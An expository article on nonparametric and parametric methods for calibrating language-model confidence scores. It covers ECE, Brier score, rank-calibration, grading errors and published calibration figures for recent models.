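# Nonparametric calibration of confidence in language model answers

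## What calibrated confidence is and which methods are nonparametric

A language model can give a confidence with each answer, meaning its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should be correct, but there may be only 70. Calibration research measures such gaps between confidence and accuracy and tries to close them. Nonparametric methods do this by checking how often earlier answers with similar confidence were correct, without assuming a formula that links confidence to accuracy.

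The number is a confidence score, running from 0 to 1. Whoever grades the answer records a correctness label Y, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Scores are calibrated when, among answers that receive confidence p, a share p is correct:

$$E[Y \mid \text{confidence} = p] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Because Y is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it equals 1, so the condition matches the one that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sets out for image and text classifiers. In the paper's example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The condition applies to groups of answers, so a single wrong answer at 90% does not violate it. A finite test cannot confirm the condition exactly, because a score can take any value in the range and few answers share the same one. Researchers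 therefore pool nearby scores into bins and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across bins, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Where the score comes from

The oldest source of confidence scores is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the product over an answer's tokens is the probability of the whole answer. This product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often average over length or divide by the total for a list of candidate answers. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) used the second method with T5, BART and GPT-2, which were strong models at the time, and found them poorly calibrated. On a hard multiple-choice test, T5's ECE was about 0.25. The paper also found that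 the probability can depend heavily on an answer's wording, although the user wants to know whether the claim is true. For a question about someone who had practised for months before a driving test, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.04 when the answer contained "devoted" and 0.94 when it contained "dedicated".

One way around this is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), the model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows the question and that answer, with the options "True" and "False". The probability the model gives to "True", called P(True), is the confidence score. With models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) was useful for separating right from wrong answers on trivia, arithmetic and code, but it was poorly calibrated unless the prompt also contained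 worked examples. The researchers also trained a second score, P(IK) for "I know", which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. It was well calibrated on the trivia questions used for training but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

Agreement among samples needs no access to probabilities. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measures confidence as the share of replies that give the same answer. This requires a rule for which replies count as the same. One method from 2023, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), groups two replies when a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. The intuition is that a model will repeat an answer it has learned well. But it can also repeat a mistake, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025)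 notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

Finally, the model can write its confidence as a number or a phrase. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to do this on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, with its success rate on each type of question as the target. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, got verbalized confidence from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude by prompting alone. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.256 when the score was agreement among ten samples, and 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

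Those older results do not settle which source of confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that rank verbalized, token and agreement scores differently, and shows that the ranking can change with how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same. Verbalized confidence can be nearly useless in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

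Part of the miscalibration comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared raw and instruction-tuned versions of six open models (Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion, Gemma 3 at 4 and 27 billion) on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Qwen3 4B, tuning plus the chat format raised accuracy from 68% to 73% and ECE from 0.04 to 0.24. Across the six models, ECE rose by 0.158 on average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any, so it is hard to tell from their makers' documents whether the largest commercial models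 have the same problem.

### Recalibration, with a formula or without one

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence scores without changing the model. It uses a calibration set of answers to questions not used in training, each with a raw confidence score and a correctness label. It fits a recalibration map to these pairs, which is a function that takes a raw score and returns a corrected one. In the opening example, the map sends 0.9 to 0.7. Testing the map requires a separate set of answers, because the map will look better than it is on the answers used to fit it.

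The calibration set also has to resemble the questions that come later. Jiang and colleagues fitted a single correction number on one group of question sets and applied it to another. The fitted value was 1.35, but 1.13 would have been best for the second group, so the correction turned overconfident scores into underconfident ones.

That number was a temperature, and temperature scaling is the simplest parametric method, meaning one that fixes the formula in advance and fits only a few numbers in it. Its parent is Platt scaling, from 1999. Platt scaling first turns a score p into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then computes the corrected score q from a logistic curve:

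$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

The calibration set determines a and b. Leathart and Polaczuk (2020) point out in *Temporal Probability Calibration* that the method assumes a straight-line relation between its input and the log-odds of being right, so the input has to be on the log-odds scale. Temperature scaling drops b and divides the input by one number T, so a = 1/T. With several answer options, the same T divides all the logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its probabilities. Guo and colleagues made the method standard for neural networks, though Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

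A confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by T = 2.6 gives 0.85, or a confidence of 0.70, which corrects the opening example with a single parameter. This value of T is realistic, since Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an assistant-style model on three different tests. But the same T also turns 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.6 into 0.54, regardless of how often answers at those levels were right. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 for every T. If only 30% of the answers at that level are correct, temperature scaling cannot correct the score. Platt scaling can, through b, but b shifts the log-odds of every other score by the same amount.

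Nonparametric methods correct confidence scores without assuming a fixed formula that relates them to accuracy. Histogram binning sorts the calibration answers into confidence bins and replaces each score with its bin's observed accuracy. Isotonic regression also uses the calibration answers to set the bin boundaries, and requires only that the corrected score never decrease as the raw score rises. Venn–Abers prediction builds on isotonic regression and returns a pair of probabilities, with a wider gap between them indicating more uncertainty about the correct probability. Conformal prediction returns a set or range of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, provided that calibration and test questions are exchangeable (that is, shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution). Replacing scores with observed accuracy also works when the scores take only a few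 fixed values. For example, an answer on which seven of ten samples agree, or one that the model calls "likely", can be given the accuracy that such answers had in the calibration set.

Histogram binning is called nonparametric because no equation relates the value in one bin to the value in the next. The name is a little loose, since a histogram with ten bins has ten fitted numbers.

Parametric and nonparametric methods fail in different ways. For example, a model's answers might be right 55% of the time at every raw score from 0.6 to 0.85, and 90% of the time above that. A logistic curve cannot stay flat and then jump, so it will be too low at some scores and too high at others, even with a larger calibration set. Bins would capture the jump, but each bin needs enough answers. If the true accuracy in a bin is 70% and the bin holds ten answers, the standard error is 14 percentage points,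 and about one time in seven the bin will show five or fewer right. With 100 answers, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Ten bins of that size require about a thousand graded answers, while fitting a single temperature can require far fewer.

Small calibration sets can make parametric methods unreliable too. Mattei and Loureiro consider a calibration set on which the model happens to make no mistakes. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which gives every later answer a confidence of 100%. They suggest forbidding any correction that raises the model's confidence.

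A comparison on image classifiers in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) gives some idea of the tradeoff. It used 5,000 calibration images for each of two datasets. The table gives ECE in percent for one network, VGG19.

| Picture set | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
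|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 7.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 13.0 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling with ten classes and clearly worse with a hundred, possibly because this version fits a separate curve for each class and may have had too few examples. Both methods made calibration worse for a small network on the much larger ImageNet collection, where ECE rose from 3.0 to 5.9 with temperature scaling and to 6.2 with isotonic regression. Tomani and colleagues also warn that nonparametric maps can lower a classifier's accuracy, because correcting each class separately may change which class ranks highest. This is mostly not a problem when a language model has already given its answer, because the map changes only the confidence attached to that answer.

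### Calibrated and useless

If the model in the opening example assigns 90% confidence to every answer, the recalibration map will change each 90% to 70%. The new confidences are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help in deciding which answers to check because they are all the same.

Lin and colleagues compared their trained GPT-3 with a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, chosen on the training questions. On new multiplication and division problems, the baseline's calibration error was 8.5 points, against 19.0 for the trained model, and the two had nearly the same mean squared error. The trained model was clearly better on both measures only in a second test, where GPT-3's accuracy was much higher than in training.

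Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is separate from calibration. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Giving every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing. For example, if 70 of 100 answers are right, a constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. A model that gives 0.9 to 50 of the answers, 45 of them right, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of them right, is equally well calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.74. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness label, depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and it is 0.21 for the constant and 0.17 for the model.

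AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing map does not change it. A map with flat steps, like the one from isotonic regression, can merge neighbouring scores into ties but cannot reverse their order. Recalibration with either kind of map can make a score reflect how poorly it separates right answers from wrong ones, but cannot move right answers above wrong ones that the raw score had ranked higher.

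### Answering first and hedging afterwards

In ordinary conversation, a language model tends to state its answer first and then say how sure it is if the user asks or the prompt requires it. Confidence stated in this order is called answer-first confidence, and a hedge is any word or phrase in it that signals a degree of certainty, such as "probably". The order could matter because the model computes each new token from the text so far, which already includes the answer when it produces the hedge.

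Several experiments suggest that committing to an answer makes a model favor it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models a question with a proposed answer and varied only whether the answer appeared as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. Confidence in the model's "own" answer was higher by 16 points on average with P(True), 18 with written percentages and 27 with phrases. The proposed answers included every wrong option, so the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities and then let it answer again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible.

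In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B with its reasoning mode off) answer, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to release or withhold the answer. Confidence reported on a scale of labelled classes predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Reported confidence predicted whether the model would later release the answer better than it predicted correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) provides similar evidence from model internals, tracing inflated confidence to a compact circuit that responds to the committed answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

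In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence from altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B at different points in the text. They found that a representation of confidence forms at the first position after the answer, before the model reports it, and carries information beyond the token probabilities. They interpret this as the model automatically evaluating its answer and later retrieving the result, rather than making up a justification when asked. But this evaluation happens after the answer is complete, so the finding does not rule out an effect of commitment to the answer.

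Recalibration can correct the effect of answering first if it adds roughly the same amount to every score, because a map learned from answer-first scores will subtract that amount. If answering first instead pushes the scores of right and wrong answers alike up to 95%, the map can lower that score but can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

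## Measuring calibration in short answers and generated text

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, gives more weight to bins that hold more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_b) - \text{acc}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, |B_b| is the number in bin b, and conf and acc are that bin's average confidence and its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident ones below it and underconfident ones above it, so the diagram shows the direction of each gap, which ECE does not.

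Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and gets seven right, then gives ten with confidence 0.6 and gets eight right. With one bin for each score, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in both bins, so ECE is 0.2. With a single bin for all twenty answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0 because the overconfidence at 0.9 cancels the underconfidence at 0.6. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, so an ECE figure is hard to interpret without the number of bins.

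### Bins, noise and kernels

Using many narrow bins avoids the cancellation but adds noise, because each bin has few answers from which to estimate accuracy. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's error, so the errors from this noise do not average out, and even perfectly calibrated scores get an ECE above zero.

Bins can have equal width, such as ten bins of 0.1 each, or equal mass, with each bin holding the same number of answers. Language models give mostly high scores, which leaves many equal-width bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins have similar amounts of noise, but they become very narrow where scores crowd together and very wide elsewhere, and a wide bin can hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out.

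A kernel estimate does without bins. For each answer i, it estimates the accuracy at that answer's confidence c_i as a weighted average of the other answers' correctness labels, with more weight on answers whose confidence is close:

$$\hat R_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} k_h(c_i, c_j)\, Y_j}{\sum_{j \neq i} k_h(c_i, c_j)}$$

The bandwidth h determines how fast the weight k_h falls with distance. A very wide bandwidth gives every answer nearly the same estimate, the overall accuracy. If the bandwidth is very narrow, each answer's estimate is just the label of its nearest neighbour. When scores of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated, that label equals 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average squared distance from 0.7 is 0.21, even though the true calibration error is zero.

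### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score needs neither bins nor a bandwidth, because it compares each confidence score directly with its label. If answers with confidence c have a true accuracy of R, their expected Brier score splits into two parts:

$$E[(c - Y)^2] = (c - R)^2 + R(1 - R)$$

The first part of the Brier score is squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the score sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In the twenty-answer example, the Brier score is 0.225, of which 0.04 is squared calibration error and 0.185 is refinement.

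The formula also shows that reporting the true probability, c = R, gives the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, the overall accuracy. ECE was 0.00 both for this constant and for an oracle that knew which answers were right. The Brier score was 0.25 for the constant and 0.00 for the oracle.

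The Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on calibration, so a lower score may just mean a more accurate model. For example, a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25 if it is right half the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time.

The same split helps with choosing a bandwidth. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, show that noise in the estimated accuracy raises the calibration part and lowers the refinement part by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum. They pick the bandwidth at which the estimated sum for each answer comes closest to that answer's actual squared error. For right-or-wrong labels and squared mismatches, this amounts to minimizing

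$$\sum_i (1 - 2c_i)^2\,(\hat R_i - Y_i)^2$$

which measures how well an answer's neighbours predict its label, with little weight on scores near 0.5. The usual alternative picks the bandwidth that makes the observed scores themselves most probable, and it tends to choose bandwidths that are far too narrow.

Zhou and colleagues tested estimators on image classifiers and on older text classifiers that predict the star rating of Amazon reviews. For one of the text classifiers, BERT, the average error in estimating squared calibration error was 0.021 with 15 equal-width bins, 0.034 with 15 bins adapted to the data, 0.009 with the usual kernel bandwidth and 0.004 with their bandwidth. The last figure is probably too low, because the true calibration error on real data is unknown and the researchers used their own method on a larger pool of examples as the reference. But their method was also the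 best at estimating the error class by class on simulated data, where the true error is known.

### When a model uses only a few numbers

Kernels and narrow bins are useful when scores spread over the whole range, but verbalized confidence scores do not. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify texts from four datasets: two of movie-review sentiment, one of product searches and one of question topics. On one of the sentiment datasets, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

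With so few confidence values, a user has few places to set a cutoff. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next cutoff rejected 39.7%, so a user who needed 98% accuracy, only 0.1 points more, had to reject another 16.1% of all answers.

The clustering also distorts comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy on the remaining answers against the share rejected and report the area under the curve. When there are few distinct scores, the curve has few points, and the area depends on how researchers join them. Straight lines assume that accuracy rises gradually between two cutoffs. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider it correct to use steps, which hold accuracy flat until the next real cutoff. The table gives their averages over the four datasets for Qwen3-32B.

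| Source of confidence | Share of answers on the five commonest values | Area with straight lines | Area with steps | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.296 |
| Verbalized, one guess | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.235 |
| Verbalized, two guesses | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.202 |
| Average of several verbalized scores | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.238 |
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.283 |

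Agreement among samples falls from first place to last. Part of the reason must be a convention that sets accuracy to 100% when the user rejects every answer. If all four samples agree on most answers, a straight line from that large tied group to the endpoint implies a steady gain in accuracy. But a user could only reject members of the group at random, which would leave its accuracy unchanged.

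When a model writes "95" as its confidence, it also assigns probabilities to the other digits it could have written in each place. If these probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues propose replacing each digit with its probability-weighted average. On the same sentiment set, this increases the number of distinct scores from eight to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy then requires rejecting only 28.1% of answers. The area with steps rises from 0.713 to 0.736. ECE barely changes, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the finer scores still need recalibration.

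Clustered confidence values can also make ECE look more reliable than it is. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports ECE for five models that answered questions about tables, and each model's ECE is identical to three decimals with 10, 15 and 20 bins, as one would expect if each bin contains a single popular value, because moving the boundaries then changes nothing. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ECE and Brier score are both 0.234 and AUROC is 0.522. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would produce almost the same pattern, with ECE and Brier score both equal to its error rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash has nearly the same ECE, 0.235, but an AUROC of 0.812, so its confidence is far more useful for finding mistakes.

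When scores cluster on a few values, the natural choice for histogram binning is one bin per value. If half the answers have a score of 0.95, the researcher can't really make equal-mass bins without splitting tied answers arbitrarily.

### Grading generated text

All these measures take the correctness label as given. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but a written answer needs a grader. The simplest grader is exact match, which compares the answer with a reference text after minor clean-up. It rejects correct answers that are worded or formatted differently from the reference. In one set of trivia questions, GPT-3.5 answered that "A soccer match" provoked a war between Honduras and El Salvador, while the reference answer was "a football match". For another question, the model wrote "£100" and the reference was "100 pounds".

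Similarity scores are less strict. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference's word sequence appears in the answer, and other scores compare numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. A language model can also judge whether the answer matches the reference, or rate the match from 0 to 100. Similarity scores and ratings are graded, but ECE and AUROC require each answer to be marked right or wrong, so researchers usually pick a threshold and count everything above it as right.

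The ROUGE-L threshold for counting an answer as correct can change which confidence method looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, varied this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probability of the answer's tokens looked worse than other measures at separating right from wrong answers when the threshold was below 0.2, and best when it was above 0.8, even though the answers and the scores were the same. There is no principled way to set the threshold.

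Grading errors go straight into calibration error. Suppose the true accuracy in a bin is a, the grader marks a share α of right answers wrong, and it marks a share β of wrong answers right. The accuracy that the researcher sees is

$$a_{\text{observed}} = a(1 - \alpha) + (1 - a)\beta$$

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 82%, and a true accuracy of 10% as 18%. Perfectly calibrated scores then look overconfident when confidence is high and underconfident when it is low. A larger calibration set does not help, because the error is systematic and does not average out. A recalibration map fitted to these labels estimates the probability that the grader accepts an answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is right.

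Grading errors can also depend on the answering model. A judge that shares that model's misconceptions will mark its confident mistakes as correct, which hides overconfidence. Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade eleven models, including GPT-4o itself, and listed bias in the judge as a limitation.

The reference answers may be wrong too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to an encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. If the share is that high, a model that answered all of those questions correctly with 95% confidence would be marked right on only about 70% of them,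 and would appear about 25 points overconfident.

### Rank-calibration

Calibration is also harder to measure for generated text because many of the best-known uncertainty measures are not on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, has no upper limit. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. It can exceed 100 on TriviaQA. ECE compares a score with an accuracy, so these values must be converted before ECE can be applied.

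Huang and colleagues ask for something weaker than calibration: on average, answers with lower uncertainty should be better. Let U be an uncertainty measure, A the correctness of an answer (graded or not), and reg(u) the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. U is rank-calibrated if, for every value u,

$$P(U \le u) = P(\text{reg}(U) \ge \text{reg}(u))$$

An answer among the 10% least uncertain should therefore belong to a group whose average correctness is in the top 10%. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average departure from this equality, with U′ standing for the uncertainty of a second, independently drawn answer:

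$$\text{RCE} = E_U\Bigl[\,\bigl|P_{U'}(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)) - P_{U'}(U' \le U)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

To estimate the RCE, the researchers sort answers into equal-mass bins by uncertainty and compute each bin's average correctness. For each bin, they then find the gap between the share of other bins that are at least as correct and the share that are at most as uncertain. The RCE is the average size of these gaps. Suppose four bins, from least to most uncertain, have average correctness 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. One of the other three bins is more correct than the first and none is less uncertain, so the first bin's gap is 1/3. The second bin's gap is also 1/3, because no other bin is more correct but one is less uncertain. The last two bins have no gap, so the RCE is 1/6, or about 0.17.

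A can be a ROUGE-L score or a judge's rating, so no threshold is necessary. The scale of U does not matter either. For right-or-wrong labels, Huang and colleagues prove that some strictly decreasing map turns any rank-calibrated measure into a calibrated confidence score. They also prove that a measure with a low RCE can have a low or high ECE, because for any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

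The experiments used Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-3.5-turbo, all now several generations old. The four datasets were TriviaQA (11,322 questions), Natural Questions (3,600 questions that people had typed into Google), SQuAD (10,570 questions about a passage supplied in the prompt) and Meadow (1,000 abstracts of COVID-19 papers, for which the model had to write titles). Only GPT-3.5-turbo was tested on Meadow. The table shows RCE (lower is better) for GPT-3.5-turbo, with answers graded by ROUGE-L. "Sample dissimilarity" is one minus the average similarity between pairs of sampled answers.

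| Dataset | Verbalized confidence | Sample dissimilarity | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | Semantic entropy after histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.181 | 0.126 | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| SQuAD | 0.168 | 0.270 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Meadow | 0.289 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

For this model, plain negative log-likelihood beat the more elaborate measures. For example, the model correctly answered Roberta Flack when asked which singer had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face". Negative log-likelihood ranked this answer among the 5% least uncertain, while semantic entropy ranked it among the 14% most uncertain.

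The ranking did not hold for the other models. With Llama-2-7b on TriviaQA, negative log-likelihood had an RCE of 0.206, while sample dissimilarity had only 0.026. The chat version showed the same reversal on Natural Questions, but on SQuAD negative log-likelihood was again better. These results give no general reason to prefer one measure, so a new model needs its own test.

The last column tests equal-mass histogram binning. Huang and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, fitted the bins on one half and measured RCE on the other. RCE fell by about 40% to 65%. The new score is also easier to interpret, though when ROUGE-L is the grade, it predicts a degree of word overlap, not the probability that an answer is right. Because both halves came from the same dataset, the result does not show that the fitted bins would work on questions from other datasets, as the researchers acknowledge.

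Binning can lower RCE because it can change the order of scores. In the twenty-answer example, it would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.8, placing the second group above the first. Reordering is also risky, because the difference between 7 and 8 right answers out of ten could easily be chance. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the order and leaves RCE unchanged. Huang and colleagues say isotonic regression also leaves RCE unchanged, but that seems too strong. In the example, isotonic regression would give all twenty answers a confidence of 0.75, and the RCE would be zero by the definition above, because tied scores cannot be in the wrong order.

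Their estimator handles ties differently from the definition. It spreads tied answers over several bins, so chance differences in correctness between those bins count as errors. When every score is the same, the estimator returns about 0.5, while the definition gives 0. The figure for verbalized confidence on Natural Questions, 0.487, is close to 0.5, so it may reflect scores clustering on a few values more than scores ranking answers in the wrong order.

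Rank-calibration does not require confidence scores to match accuracy. A model that gives confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 to groups of answers that are right 60%, 40% and 20% of the time has an RCE of zero. A user could use its scores to decide which answers to check first, but not whether an answer is reliable enough to act on. RCE also ignores the size of an ordering mistake, so two neighbouring bins in the wrong order add the same amount whether their accuracies are 81% and 80% or 90% and 30%.

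### Rewording the prompt, changing the answer

ECE, the Brier score and RCE are averages over many questions, so they do not show how a confidence score changes when a question is reworded or when the model gives a different answer. Xia and colleagues tested this with ten confidence methods on eleven models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families, using 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets.

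For the first test, they varied only the instruction, using ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much confidence varied among versions that led to equivalent answers. For the second, they sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the differences in confidence within the largest group with those between the largest and smallest groups. They call a method sensitive if the differences between groups are clearly larger.

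Most methods varied little with the wording of the prompt, but a method with low calibration error could still vary. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the probability of the answer's tokens had an average ECE of 0.08 but a standard deviation of about 6 points across wordings. A small classifier trained on the models' internal activations had an ECE of 0.15 and varied by 11 points.

Insensitivity to meaning was much more common. P(IK), which predicts success from the question alone, had an ECE of 0.06 on SciQ but a sensitivity of 0.00, because it gives two contradictory answers the same confidence even though at most one of them can be right. Verbalized confidence does depend on the answer, but its sensitivity on SciQ was only 0.03. P(True), which comes from asking the model whether a given answer is true, had a sensitivity of 0.18 on SciQ and 0.25 on PopQA, which includes many questions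 about obscure facts. Its ECE was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.33 on PopQA, both worse than P(IK)'s.

Insensitive scores can still pass the usual tests because some questions are easier than others. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that depended only on the difficulty of the question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score can help decide which questions to send to a human expert, but it cannot help choose between two candidate answers to the same question. High sensitivity is not enough to show that a score is useful, because the measure does not check whether confidence moved in the right direction. Random scores in the simulation had a sensitivity of 0.18.

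### Published figures for 2026 models

The makers' reports leave calibration out, so figures for recent commercial models come from outside tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measures ECE when models fill gaps in proofs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares stated confidence with accuracy when models answer questions as agents.

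Humanity's Last Exam reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than ECE calculated with the same bins. The figures in the table date from February 2026.

| Model | Test | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | Brier score | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | Brier score | 0.103 |
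| GPT-5, standard reasoning | ConfidenceBench | Brier score | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ConfidenceBench | Brier score | 0.367 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gaps in proofs | ECE | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Gaps in proofs | ECE | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gaps in proofs | ECE | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Agentic questions | Gap for answers at 90–100% confidence | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | Humanity's Last Exam | Root-mean-square error | 0.46 |
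| GPT-5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | Root-mean-square error | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | Root-mean-square error | 0.50 |

On ConfidenceBench, random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The best models scored about the same, though one volunteer and 200 questions allow only a rough comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, and scored 0.103. With 82.7% confidence in every answer it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence tended to be higher when its answers were correct.

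GPT-5.6-sol's confidence scores also clustered. In the version of the test without buried evidence, 123 answers had confidence between 90% and 100%. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct, a gap of more than four times the standard error. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores were more widely spread. In the proof test, models with similar overall ECE differed in calibration at the highest confidence level, where the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

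Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam has improved since the benchmark was published in early 2025, when models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model answers 54.8% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 39 points, and the second answers 46.5% correctly with an error of 20. Published figures also lag behind new models. For example, the leaderboard lists Sonnet 5.5's accuracy, 46.1%, but not its calibration error.

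Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench but overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, where its calibration error was 46 points and its accuracy was 34%. Question selection probably explains much of the difference. According to Scale Labs, a question could enter the exam only if several leading models failed it (or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance), which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. A recalibration map fitted to ConfidenceBench would raise this model's confidence and so worsen its overconfidence on the exam.

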